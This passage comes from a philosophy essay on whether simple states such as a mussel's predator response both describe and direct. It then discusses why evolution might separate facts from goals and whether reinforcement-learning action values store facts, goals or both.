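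This test is hard to run. Suppose an experimenter always releases fresh water into the tank soon after the scent of crab, and the mussels learn to close their shells as soon as they detect the scent. They might be using the fact that a crab is near to predict fresh water, or conditioning could simply have attached a second response to the whole state.

Better evidence would come from mussels that had also learned not to clump, because the experimenter had made clumping harmful. If they still closed their shells at the scent, they would seem to be using the fact without the directive. Even then, the directive might be present with the movement blocked. Millikan mentions the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that people imagine movements in this way, with the brain preparing the movement much as usual but blocking its normal route to the muscles.

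The test therefore gives its clearest results when an animal uses a fact for many unrelated purposes, as people do with a belief about where an umbrella is. As far as anyone knows, mussels do nothing like this, so it is reasonable to treat their state as undivided.

### One content without a translation

If the mussel can never use one half of the state without the other, saying that the state has two contents may seem odd. Harms (2004), in *Information and Meaning in Evolutionary Processes*, offers an alternative called primitive content, which also applies to the signals in Lewis's games. According to *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, this content depends on two rules, which Harms calls conventions. A tracking convention specifies the condition that makes a signal true, and a consequence convention specifies the proper response to it.

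The mussel's tracking rule is to enter the state when a predator is near, and its response rule is to join the other mussels when in that state. Neither rule would have been useful alone, because receptors that detect crabs don't help a mussel that doesn't respond, and clumping at random times wastes chances to feed.

Harms thinks that we can't translate primitive content into human language. Philosophers usually explain the meaning of a sentence by starting with a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, and they treat a command as a special use of one. If Harms is right, this isn't a good model for simpler signals, because statements of fact are themselves a specialised kind of signal. No English sentence quite fits the mussel's state:

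- "There's a predator nearby" leaves out what to do.
- "Join the others!" leaves out the predator.
- "There's a predator nearby, so join the others" includes both, but adds an inference that the mussel doesn't make.

According to Oller and Griebel in *Theoretical and Methodological Tools for Comparison and Evolutionary Modeling of Communication Systems*, Harms thinks an alarm call might give both information and a command, or neither. Harms describes such primitive content as "untranslatable but not unanalyzable", since we can explain both of the call's rules in English even if no English sentence has the same meaning.

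Harms also applies this idea to ethics. If warning cries can be true without being statements of fact, moral judgements might be true in a similar way. In an abstract listed on PhilPeople, Harms argues that all signalling systems have objective truth conditions, though these are relative to the history of the species that uses them.

Millikan's work on language suggests that Harms overstates the difference between primitive signals and human sentences. She thinks some English sentences are also undivided, describing and directing at once. Her examples include "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" and an announcement in a university catalogue that professors will hold office hours every day during registration week. The announcement is an ordinary declarative sentence, but it both tells students what to expect and gives professors an intention.

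However, these sentences describe the same thing that they direct. The mussel's state describes a predator and directs the mussel to its neighbours, and English sentences that describe one thing and direct another are harder to find. Shouting "Crab!" on a beach comes close, but people who hear it still have to work out what to do. So Harms may be right about the mussel even if Millikan is right about the professors.

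Even so, the lack of a translation is weak evidence that there is only one content, because a state with two contents would also be hard to put into one sentence. It would be better evidence if the two rules couldn't change separately. But if mussels met a new species of crab, their receptors might evolve to detect it while their response stayed the same. That would be some reason to count two contents, though Harms could still treat the rules as two parts of one content. Millikan and Harms can agree about what makes the state true and what the mussel should do, so their disagreement seems to be mostly about how to count contents.

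### No fact about how to divide it

A more sceptical view is that nothing settles whether the state is a description, a directive or both. If it only describes, the mussel's body supplies the rest, because it always responds to this information by clumping. If it only directs, the receptors supply the rest, because they normally produce the directive only when a predator is near. Both accounts predict the same movements, and so does an account that includes both contents. They differ only in how they classify what goes wrong:

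| What happens | State only describes | State only directs | State does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predator is near, but the mussel joins a clump | False | Fulfilled, though pointless | False but fulfilled |
| A predator is near, but the mussel can't reach a clump | True, but the movement fails | Unfulfilled | True but unfulfilled |

Communications engineering has an even simpler example. A transmitter turns a message into code, and a receiver turns the code back into the message. Mann points out that the code can equally well inform the receiver what the original message was or instruct it which message to construct, and takes this to show that the code has primitive content that is equally indicative and imperative. Someone who thinks there is no fact about which content the code has could accept the example and conclude that "inform" and "instruct" are two names for one process.

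Huttegger thinks that interpreters can read the signals in Lewis's simplest games as either indicative or imperative. When Brutus, the dominant male in a group of wild chimpanzees in the Taï Forest, drummed on one tree and then another, the group changed direction and followed the line between the trees. When he drummed twice on the same tree, they rested for about an hour. Here Huttegger finds it hard not to read the drumming as imperative, and expects a purely indicative reading to be rather complicated. But "I'm going to rest for an hour" seems no more complicated than "Rest for an hour!" If the others always rest when Brutus does, either message would explain their behavior.

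This is a different problem from the familiar puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark things moving past, which have often been flies, and philosophers have argued over whether its state represents flies, food or small dark things. We can likewise ask whether the mussel's state concerns crabs, predators or chemicals. But if it concerns predators, we still have to decide whether it means "there's a predator nearby", "protect yourself from the predator" or both.

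Two other answers to the frog question leave open whether a state like the mussel's is a command as well as a description. *Teleosemantics* takes a state's truth condition to be the circumstance to which the behaviour it produces is appropriate. This favours reading the mussel's state as being about predators rather than chemicals, because clumping gives no protection against the chemicals themselves. Harms proposes sorting states of the world only by the stimuli and payoffs that shaped the signal. Two species of crab would then count as the same if they smelled the same to a mussel and clumping worked equally well against both.

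Millikan can reply that content depends on history as well as present behaviour. Clumping helped past mussels because predators were near, so an explanation that mentions only the clumping or only the predators is incomplete. This is a good reason not to treat either "there's a predator nearby" or "join the others" as the whole content. It is a weaker reason to say that there are definitely two contents, because the sceptic accepts the same history and denies only that it makes one way of dividing the content correct.

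### Borderline representations

Bauer thinks undivided states explain a great deal about simple organisms, which make up most of life, because such states let an organism adapt its behaviour to changing surroundings without any inference. For Bauer, this reason for believing in them doesn't depend on any particular theory of content, so if they conflict with Millikan's theory, as Artiga argues, the problem is with the theory.

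However, Bauer thinks pushmi-pullyu representations explain little or nothing about signals between complex animals, the perception of opportunities for action, or human thought and language. Experiments on adult vervets and Diana monkeys give this some support, since the monkeys seem to combine calls with other evidence. Human intentions may not pass Bauer's test either. Someone who intends to spend June in Rome can use the fact that she will be away to turn down an invitation or let out her flat. Millikan could reply that the traveller is using the whole intention each time, because its two contents coincide and neither can be used alone.

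Bauer considers undivided states marginal or borderline representations, even in simple organisms, because they work without inference. Millikan's criteria for representation are much looser. According to Oller and Griebel, even reflexes can count as pushmi-pullyu representations on her account. By Ward's test, the mussel's state would count as a directive only if it could guide the mussel to its neighbours by different routes.

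Mann also lists several philosophers, including Price and Rescorla, who distinguish reliable correlation from content that can be true or false. On their approach, the mussel's state might correlate with the presence of predators well enough to keep the mussel alive without having any content. This goes further than saying there is no fact about how its content divides. Mann doesn't draw their distinction, and treats correlations that guide successful behaviour as content.

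If Bauer is right, scepticism about dividing the content becomes more plausible, because we shouldn't expect a precise count of the contents of a state that only just qualifies as a representation.

### Could an experiment decide?

Experiments can show whether an animal can use a fact apart from a goal, and so whether its state is undivided. If it is, it is much harder to see what further result could decide whether the state has two contents, one, or no definite content, because all three views are compatible with the same receptors, movements and evolutionary history.

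The most relevant evidence would be how a mussel corrects its mistakes, because Anscombe used this to distinguish the shopper from the detective. Researchers could expose mussels to the scent of crab for weeks without any crabs, and see whether their receptors became less sensitive to it. They could also make it hard for mussels to reach a clump, and see whether they crawled differently. If false alarms changed only the receptors and failed journeys changed only the crawling, the mussel would be correcting its descriptions and its actions separately, which would be a good reason to count two contents. We would not have this reason if neither experience changed anything and only natural selection removed mussels that made mistakes.

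A sceptic could still resist the first result, because a mussel that stops responding to false alarms may have learned either that the scent is no longer evidence of a crab or that clumping at the scent is no longer worth the effort. Mann describes a similar difficulty with *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba whose cells crawl together along chemical trails when food is scarce. In a model by Pablo Iglesias, the penalty grows the further a cell strays from the right direction, and the cell may have an internal bias about which way to go. Researchers have to estimate both the penalty and the bias from how the cell moves, so either a strong bias or a low penalty for error might explain the same path.

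The choice between these views therefore depends partly on what we want a description of content to do. In *Animal metasemantics*, Gasparri (2025) asks when researchers are justified in applying terms from the study of human language to animal signals. Calling the mussel's state false or unfulfilled is justified to the extent that it helps explain why the mussel succeeds or fails. Both terms help somewhat, which gives Millikan's description a practical advantage over one that mentions only a fact or only a command. But we can record both kinds of failure without deciding whether they belong to two contents or one.

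## Why would evolution separate facts from goals?

A mussel's pushmi-pullyu state is simple to build and quick to act on. People keep facts separate from goals, so they can use their many beliefs for almost any purpose. This separation takes more machinery, so Millikan's evolutionary account has to include a reason why the separation was worth having.

Many of the proposed reasons start from the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. Godfrey-Smith states it in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of a 1996 book. Only variation that matters to the animal counts as complexity, so pebbles of many colours don't make a mussel's surroundings complex unless the colours affect what the mussel should do.

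The thesis alone doesn't favour separating facts from goals, because an animal could also handle complexity by adding more pushmi-pullyu states. To explain the separation, we need a mechanism that makes adding them a poor solution.

### Misleading cues and varied responses

Sterelny proposed such a mechanism in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) explains that Sterelny starts with "detection systems", which produce one response to one cue. For example, when hairs on a cockroach's head register a gust of air, the cockroach runs. This works well where cues are reliable, but other animals often have an interest in making them unreliable. Some fireflies find mates by approaching a particular flash pattern, and predators mimic it to lure them in.

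An animal in this position can benefit from using many cues to track one thing. Reed warblers, for example, have to tell their own eggs from cuckoo eggs in their nests. Sterelny suggests that they use an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. A cuckoo would find all of these much harder to fake than one.

An animal can also benefit from having several responses to the same thing. When it notices a predator, it might do best to flee, approach or keep watch, depending on its own condition. Sterelny thinks belief-like, decoupled states appear when an animal has both many cues and many responses.

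Using many cues makes a state's description of the world more accurate, but only a variety of responses loosens the link between that description and action. A warbler that combined five cues just to decide whether to throw out an egg would still have an undivided state, roughly "cuckoo's egg, get rid of it".

Even varied responses may not show that a state is decoupled. A vervet might hide from a nearby eagle and watch a distant one because it has two undivided states, one for near eagles and one for far ones. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, therefore suggests counting a state as decoupled if it leads to different responses when the animal has different motives. An animal that sees a fruit tree might sit under it when hot and climb it when hungry. The tree looks the same both times, so finer perception doesn't explain the difference.

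This is a better test of whether an animal has separated facts from goals, but an animal might pass it without separating them, by responding to the shadow when it is hot and to the fruit when it is hungry. Frogs seem to work like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and brain damage can remove one of these abilities without affecting the others.

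### How much storage does separation save?

The philosopher Armin Schulz thinks that the main benefit of representing facts and goals separately is efficiency. On this view, separate representations can be useful even if they only let an animal do the same things with fewer resources. Schulz's *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* summarises the argument of a 2018 book, *Efficient Cognition*, which describes two kinds of saving.

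Grouping perceptions can reduce the number of behavioural dispositions an animal needs. An animal that should take cover whenever it sees, hears or smells a predator can link each perception directly to taking cover. Or it can link them all to one state that stands for the predator, and link that state to taking cover. In *Armin W. Schulz, Efficient Cognition*, Drayson (2018) discusses an example in which grouping reduces 16 behavioural dispositions to eight. But like the warbler's many cues, grouping doesn't separate facts from goals, because a state that stands for a predator and always makes the animal take cover still both describes the world and directs action.

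The other saving comes from representing goals, which lets an animal work out its response instead of storing it. Suppose an animal regularly finds itself in 20 places and has five needs, each met at a different site. It has to know which way to go from every place for every need. If it stores a fixed link for each combination, it needs 20 × 5 = 100 links. It could instead have 20 states for where it is and five for what it needs, 25 in total, plus a mechanism that combines them to find the direction.

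Now suppose the animal acquires a sixth need, such as salt. With fixed links, it has to add 20 more, one for each place, whereas with separate states it adds only one. The difference grows with the number of needs and places, because the number of fixed links is the product of the two, while the number of separate states is their sum.

This sum leaves out the information the animal needs to choose a direction, namely where each site is and where walking in a given direction will lead. On open ground, a map and one rule for comparing positions are enough to give all 100 directions, so adding salt takes only one new state and one new mark on the map. But if the right acts followed no pattern, so that the animal had to dig in one place when thirsty and shake a branch in another when hungry, the mechanism would have to store 100 separate facts about what works, and the animal would save nothing.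 *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, a chapter of Schulz's book, accordingly traces the benefit of representing goals to patterns in how an organism responds.

The sum also leaves out the time it takes to decide. An animal with separate states has to combine them every time it acts, and Schulz accepts that this tends to be slower and to take more attention than using a fixed link. Separate states should therefore be worth having when a few cues aren't enough to settle the right response, when the response is fairly easy to work out, and when the surroundings change often. One of Schulz's examples is a great ape deciding which coalition to join. The ape might perceive an offer in countless ways, but it can often take its time and decide by considering the coalition's size and its own rank.

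Drayson doubts that we can compare the resources the two designs need so directly. An animal that works by reflex doesn't look through a table of its dispositions, so a longer table needn't take it any more time or attention. It does have to grow and maintain the connections, but nobody has shown how to compare the resources this takes with those needed to store and combine representations. The 100 links and 25 states above aren't in the same units either. The arithmetic shows how each design grows as needs and places multiply, but not at what point a real brain would do better to switch.

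### Knowing what acts achieve

Papineau thinks that knowledge of what acts achieve deserves more attention than Sterelny gives it. An animal can have this knowledge without being able to use it freely. In *Human Minds*, Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. In a sense it knows that shaking trees produces apples and that throwing apples drives predators away. But if a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, the primate won't shake the tree to get some. Its knowledge about shaking consists in a disposition to shake trees when hungry, so it can't use that knowledge for anything else.

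Means-end reasoning would let the primate put the two facts together and get apples to throw. By combining separate facts about what leads to what, an animal can find a way to do something that neither it nor its ancestors have done. This benefit differs from Schulz's because it adds new behaviour rather than reducing the resources that existing behaviour requires.

The benefit is real, but it is hard to say which animals have it. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, held that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before. *Human Minds* rejects a claim of this kind because of Pavlovian conditioning. A dog that has often heard a bell before being fed will approach the feeding place at the sound of the bell alone, even if no dog has ever gained anything by doing this. In effect, the dog has combined "bells are followed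 by food" with "approaching food leads to eating". So simple animals can combine some information, and the primate's limitation is narrower than it first seemed. It can't combine two pieces of knowledge that both consist in dispositions to act.

Experiments by the psychologist Tony Dickinson show how sophisticated such knowledge can be. Rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they don't press it. But if a brief flash comes before each delivery they didn't press for, they keep pressing, as if they had worked out that the flash accounts for the extra food. Sterelny and Papineau agree that this knowledge isn't decoupled, since in the experiments the rats use it only to press levers.

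### Do goals need their own explanation?

The arguments so far explain why an animal would represent facts without tying them to particular responses, but they don't show that it would also represent its goals. Sterelny had argued in earlier essays that the evolution of belief can be separated from the evolution of preference, and the 2003 book explains preferences separately.

Sterelny starts from the idea that an animal's body, unlike its surroundings, gains nothing by deceiving it. All the parts of the body benefit if the animal survives and reproduces, so selection should make the body's signals of thirst or cold clear and reliable. The animal can then manage with drives, which signal that something in the body is out of balance, and a built-in ranking of those drives. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks when it could act on thirst.

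Sterelny argues that drives become inadequate when an animal has many possible actions and changing needs. Preferences can be about states of the outside world, and an animal can learn new preferences and weigh them against each other. Sterelny thinks that humans, their close relatives and perhaps a few other species have such preferences, but that drives and simpler mechanisms still control much of what people do.

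Papineau doubts that the line between drives and preferences is so sharp. A male animal's sex drive aims at a change in the outside world, namely fertilising a female. Many birds and mammals also learn new wants. If an animal regularly passes a landmark on its way to food, it comes to value reaching the landmark. Sterelny points to sparrows that call others to join them at a risky feeding site, which suggests they are weighing hunger against fear. Papineau replies that any animal should be able to act on two drives at once if they don't conflict. On Papineau's view, humans want more kinds of things mainly because they can represent more kinds of things.

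Spurrett makes three other criticisms of Sterelny's account:

- **The body's signals aren't always clear.** Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect sugar. Skin temperature depends on several types of receptor, and the mix varies from about eight cold receptors per warm one on the nose to almost no cold receptors on the lips. An animal may therefore have to combine many cues to track its own needs, just as it does to track a cuckoo's egg. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, adds that genes within one body can have conflicting interests, and that parasites may interfere with its signals.
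- **A clear signal of need doesn't settle what to do.** A cold animal can shiver, huddle or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own costs and risks. A fixed ranking of drives handles such choices badly. If thirst always beat hunger, the animal would give up a large meal for a sip of water.
- **Sterelny sets the standard for preferences too high.** Sterelny looks for states that represent goals and make planning possible. Spurrett thinks the core of wanting something is the strength of the motivation, so an animal has preferences if it represents some of its available actions as more valuable than others.

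The first two criticisms are convincing, and they address a problem that Schulz had also noticed. *The benefits of rule following* (2013) argues that Sterelny doesn't make the relative advantages of drives and desires clear enough. The third criticism makes preferences easier to explain, but it doesn't explain goals. A ranking that puts drinking above eating at this waterhole, now, is still about particular acts in a particular situation. An animal could have many such rankings without having any goal that it could pursue somewhere else by other means.

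This matters for another of Spurrett's claims, that preferences may have evolved before beliefs. *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* offers model-free reinforcement learning as proof that this is possible. Here, a program learns by trial and error which actions are worth taking in which situations, without learning to predict their results. It ranks actions but stores no decoupled facts. But if each ranking both describes a situation and favours an action, it may be closer to a pushmi-pullyu state than to a preference that evolved before beliefs.

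Spurrett's argument starts from the body and doesn't depend on computers. A dog can't use the same leg to walk and scratch at the same time, so an animal with many undivided states will often have two that call for the same limb. The animal then has to choose between them, and it will choose better if the choice reflects what each action is worth. This explains why undivided states might evolve strengths that the nervous system can compare, but not why they would lose their descriptive half.

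### Intermediate stages

Animals probably didn't go straight from states like the mussel's to full beliefs and desires. Danón (2016), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, draws on Millikan's later work to distinguish "pure" pushmi-pullyu states, which directly trigger a response, from two more flexible kinds.

In one of these, the state leads to action only when the animal has a particular need. A predator that sees prey chases it if hungry and ignores it if full. Each state still directs only one action, so the animal either takes that action or doesn't. Artiga's rat, which presses a lever when it sees a light, but only if it is hungry, is an example.

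In the other case, a single object allows several actions, and the animal's needs and circumstances determine which one it performs. Chimpanzees use leaves as sponges to collect water, as napkins to wipe themselves and as cushions to sit on. The chimpanzee doesn't need a separate belief about the leaf if it has simply learned each of these uses.

With only pure states, the animal with 20 places and five needs has 20 links and always goes the same way from a given place, whatever it needs. If each state triggers action only when a particular need is present, the animal can cover every case, but this takes 100 states. If each place has one state that offers five directions, one for each need, the animal has only 20 states but still 100 links, and a need for salt would add 20 more links. This last animal passes Papineau's test because the same state leads to different actions when the animal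 has different needs. So an animal can be decoupled in Papineau's sense before it reduces the number of links by working out its responses.

These kinds of state needn't have appeared in a fixed order. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) notes that people often have to be reminded that evolution branches, because it is tempting to think that one stage leads to the next. He still allows that a few important inventions may fall into a natural order. There is some reason to expect such an order here, since an animal can't choose between several uses of a leaf according to its needs unless its needs already affect what it does. But one animal may have all of these kinds of state at once, for different parts of its life.

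### What has anyone tested?

The best formal test of the environmental complexity thesis concerns an earlier step, the evolution of sensing. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), model a jellyfish that can either swim fast all the time, which protects it from predators, or swim slowly unless it feels a touch. Sensing touch is worthwhile if the benefit of saving energy outweighs the combined harm from undetected predators and the burden of having the sensor.

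For example, suppose a predator is near 10% of the time, and a jellyfish loses 1 unit by swimming fast when it is safe and 20 units by missing a predator. If a sensor lets it slow down in 80% of safe moments, it saves 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 units on average. If it misses 10% of predators, it loses 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.2, so the sensor is worth having if it uses less than 0.52 units. If it misses 40%, it loses 0.8 and would do better to swim fast all the time.

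Turner and colleagues found that complexity favours using cues, as the thesis predicts, but that cue use can also evolve in fairly regular environments and with poor sensors, if the animal balances false alarms against missed predators well. However, a jellyfish that flees when touched uses a cue with a single state that both describes the world and directs action. The model therefore explains why an animal would acquire its first pushmi-pullyu representations, but not why it would later divide them into separate representations of facts and goals.

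Comparisons between species have similar limits. According to Turner and colleagues, jellyfish that hunt at night have more light receptors than those active by day, which supports the idea that animals devote more resources to detecting cues when they need them. *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) proposes using bacteria's genomes and signalling systems to find species likely to behave in complex ways, but warns that numbers alone aren't always a reliable guide. Neither comparison measures whether an organism can use one fact for several goals.

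Researchers could test the idea that separating facts from goals saves storage by comparing closely related species that differ in how many needs they meet in the same places. They could teach each animal where something is while it has one need, then see whether it uses the location when it has another. If separation saves storage, species with more overlapping needs should do better. Sterelny's account instead predicts that the species most misled by rivals and predators will do best. *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Browne's review of Sterelny's book, opens with a quotation that dismisses most work on the evolution of human cognition as speculation and inventive stories. That is too harsh for the storage idea, because it makes a prediction that researchers could test.

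### Where undivided states should persist

The case for separating facts from goals is weakest when an animal has to escape. A cockroach should run from a toad whether it is hungry, thirsty or looking for a mate, so it needs only one link between detecting the toad and running, and separating facts from goals wouldn't reduce that number. Delay is also dangerous. Suppose that the time taken to combine separate states raised an animal's chance of being caught from 1% to 2% per attack. Over 50 attacks, its chance of survival would fall from about 61% to about 36%, a loss that reduced storage would rarely outweigh.

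Undivided states should therefore survive even in animals that also have beliefs. Nestling tits and ground squirrels that hear an urgent alarm are in much the same position as the cockroach, but an adult tit has more time and more to gain from considering what else it knows.

Even when speed doesn't matter, an undivided state may be worth keeping if its cue is reliable and the response rarely needs to change. University of Kansas' *How a moderate form of evolutionary psychology can clarify the study of decision-making* (2018) describes Schulz's example of ants that carry anything smelling of oleic acid to the refuse pile, including living things. The ants have no need to hurry, but as long as few living things in the nest smell that way, they would gain little by checking whether something is dead.

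## Are learned action values facts, goals or both?

Ants inherit their tendency to carry away anything that smells of oleic acid, whereas an artificial neural network acquires its responses through training. Before asking whether such a network has states that both describe the world and direct action, we need some reason to think that training can give its states content.

### Can training give a state a function?

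A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training changes the strengths of these connections, called weights. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones. If that is correct, a trained network has its weights partly because of what they did earlier in training, which is the kind of history that gives hearts the function of pumping.

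Training is not a perfect match for natural selection, which works on a population whose members leave copies, while training usually changes one network. The first of Millikan's two conditions for a proper function requires copies. Shea avoids this problem by treating learning from feedback as a separate source of functions. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whatever evolution favoured in the child's ancestors. A network could acquire functions from feedback in the same way.

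Another difference is that gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the error on recent examples and adjusts the weight accordingly. It doesn't try out various weights and keep the ones that worked. So a weight may have its present value because that value would have reduced the error, rather than because it did. This difference is less important because training takes many steps, and weights that change little in the later steps do so because the network was already producing small errors with them.

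There is also an old counterexample to the idea that anything that persists because of its effects has a function. If a hose leaks gas and the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, the leak persists because the fumes prevent repairs, but preventing repairs isn't its function. Shea excludes the leak by allowing only a few processes to create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

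A more practical doubt is whether the history of training helps explain what we want to explain. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, and a law firm then uses it to draft contracts. To explain how it drafts them, we might care more about what the model's parts contribute now, which is Cummins's notion of function, than about why training kept them. The choice between these notions of function makes little difference at first for the simple learners below, because they do the same task during and after training.

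Philosophers have begun to apply teleosemantics to networks. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory uses a version that, like Millikan's, emphasises consumers. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for words, and a program learns these lists from the contexts where the words appear. Mallory argues that the embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe those contexts.

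Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the division between facts and goals matters in practice, because an AI system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. But he also allows that belief and desire may be crude categories for such systems, and that researchers may have to devise better ones. Learned action values are a good test of whether the two categories are adequate, because we can say exactly what these values store.

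### How a program learns what actions are worth

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing without showing what it should have done. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. It then gets a reward, and its surroundings move to a new state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, though later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its full amount, and a reward two steps later for 0.81.

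An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. The method called Q-learning stores an estimate of this number for each state and action. After every action, it updates the estimate in two steps:

δ = R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × δ

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action available there. The difference δ is the prediction error, which is positive if things turned out better than the agent estimated and negative if they turned out worse. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves in response.

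Suppose an agent has to go through a door and then pull a lever to get a reward of 10. Both actions start with a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no discounting. On the first visit, the door's value stays at 0 because going through it brings no reward and the lever's value is still 0. The lever's value then rises to 1. On the second visit, the door's value rises to 0.1 because the lever's value is now 1. If the agent keeps returning, both values approach 10, although going through the door never brings a reward itself.

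Butlin thinks that learning of this kind gives a system goals, because the agent learns to choose actions for what they contribute to later reward. AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct ones, has the function of classifying images but no goal. Its answers don't affect which image comes next, so it can't learn to produce one answer for the sake of a later one. On Butlin's account, though, goals belong to whole systems, so an agent could have the goal of getting reward without any internal state that represents it.

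Q-learning is called model-free because the agent doesn't learn what its actions lead to. Agents that use model-based methods do learn this. In R-Max, for example, the agent keeps one table of the state it expects after each action and another of the reward it expects in each state. It uses both to calculate several steps ahead, then takes the action that starts the most rewarding sequence. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) compares model-free agents to fast, automatic human thinking because the agents react without anticipating. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that agents that search ahead with a model can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

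### Two levers

Suppose an agent can press a left lever for food, worth 10, or a right lever for water, worth 4. Nothing follows the reward, so each update moves the pressed lever's value a tenth of the way towards that reward. After long training, the stored values are 10 and 4, and the agent always presses the lever with the higher value. An engineer then sets the reward for food to 0.

The Q-learning agent keeps pressing the left lever. The lever's value falls by 10% each time, to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. After eight presses it is 4.30, and after nine it is 3.87, so the agent presses the right lever on its tenth turn.

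A model-based agent stores "the left lever gives food" separately from "food is worth 10". When it learns that food is worth nothing, it changes the second entry, works out that the left lever is worth nothing, and switches levers at once. It could learn this away from the levers, for example by finding food on the floor. The same discovery wouldn't change the Q-learning agent's value for the left lever. The advantage comes from storing the two entries separately rather than from learning faster. If the model-based agent could get food only from the lever, and lowered its estimate of food's value by a tenth each time, it would also need nine presses.

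The delay is longer when the reward is further away. Suppose each lever is in its own room, and the agent starts outside and has to choose a door. The left door's value can't fall until the left lever's value has fallen, and it takes 20 visits to drop below 4.

In a second case, the agent starts again with stored values of 10 and 4. Food is still worth 10, but the left lever no longer delivers it. Each press brings a reward of 0, so the lever's stored value falls to 9, 8.1 and 7.29 as before, and the agent again switches after nine presses. The first case changed only the goal and this one changes only what the left lever delivers, but the stored value is identical at every step, so nobody could tell from it which change had occurred.

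A model-based agent would change a different entry in each case, and this would affect what it did next. If it knew that a third lever also gave food, it would press that lever after the second change but not after the first.

Even before either change, the value of 10 isn't enough to work out what the lever does or how much the result is worth. The lever might always give food worth 10, or it might give food worth 20 half the time, and many other combinations of outcome and worth would produce the same number. But if an agent had learned separate values for many different goals, comparing them might show where its actions lead.

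### What rats do

In 1981, before Q-learning was invented, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Tony Dickinson ran a similar test on rats. The rats pressed a lever to get one kind of food and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, so that they came to dislike it. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food, so that the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

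In this experiment, which used a procedure called outcome devaluation, rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. They must have learned which food the lever produced and combined this with their new dislike. A Q-learning agent would have pressed as much as before at the start of the test. Dickinson's other experiments, in which rats pressed less once food came just as often without pressing, are closer to the case where pressing no longer affects whether food comes but the food keeps its value.

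Adams found a year later that rats with much more training kept pressing for food they now disliked. Psychologists described the early pressing as goal-directed and the later pressing as a habit. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the change by proposing that the brain has two controllers. One depends on the prefrontal cortex and uses a model to look ahead to the outcomes of actions, while the other depends on part of the striatum, deep in the brain, and uses stored values. They proposed that the controller with the less uncertain estimates guides action. Stored values are unreliable after a few trials, so the model-based controller would guide action at first. Long training makes the stored values reliable, so pressing would then become a habit.

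Later findings have complicated this account. Long training doesn't reliably produce habits in people, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce them. The two controllers also seem less separate than the theory suggested. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) found that midbrain dopamine cells in rats respond even to a cue never paired with a reward, if the rat can infer the cue's value from what it knows about other cues. Many neuroscientists had thought that these cells signalled the δ of a model-free learner.

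Dopamine cells may carry some of the information that Q-learning leaves out. *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations* describes experiments in which rats' dopamine neurons responded when the sensory features of an expected reward changed but its value stayed the same. In the lever example, Q-learning's δ would be zero if the left lever started giving a different food that was also worth 10. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original prediction-error account "probably too simple" in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*.

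We also don't know whether brains store action values at all. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) note in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that the evidence for them is weaker than researchers once thought. So although a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it dislikes behaves like a Q-learning agent, we can't conclude that its brain stores action values as the agent does.

### Storing where actions lead

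Dayan proposed a design between the two in 1993, called the successor representation. For each state, the agent stores how many times it expects to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward in each state separately, and finds a state's value by multiplying the two and adding up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, and R(s′) is the reward there. The value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all s′, and an action's value can be calculated the same way. If the reward is 10 for food and 4 for water, pressing the left lever has a value of 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10, because it leads to one visit to food and none to water.

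If food becomes worthless and the agent learns this elsewhere, the calculation immediately gives 0 and the agent switches. But if the lever stops delivering food, the agent has to relearn the expected visits. With a learning rate of 0.1, these fall from 1 to 0.9 after one press and 0.81 after two, so the agent needs nine presses to switch, just like the Q-learning agent.

| Design | What it stores | Food becomes worthless | Left lever stops giving food |
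|---|---|---|---|
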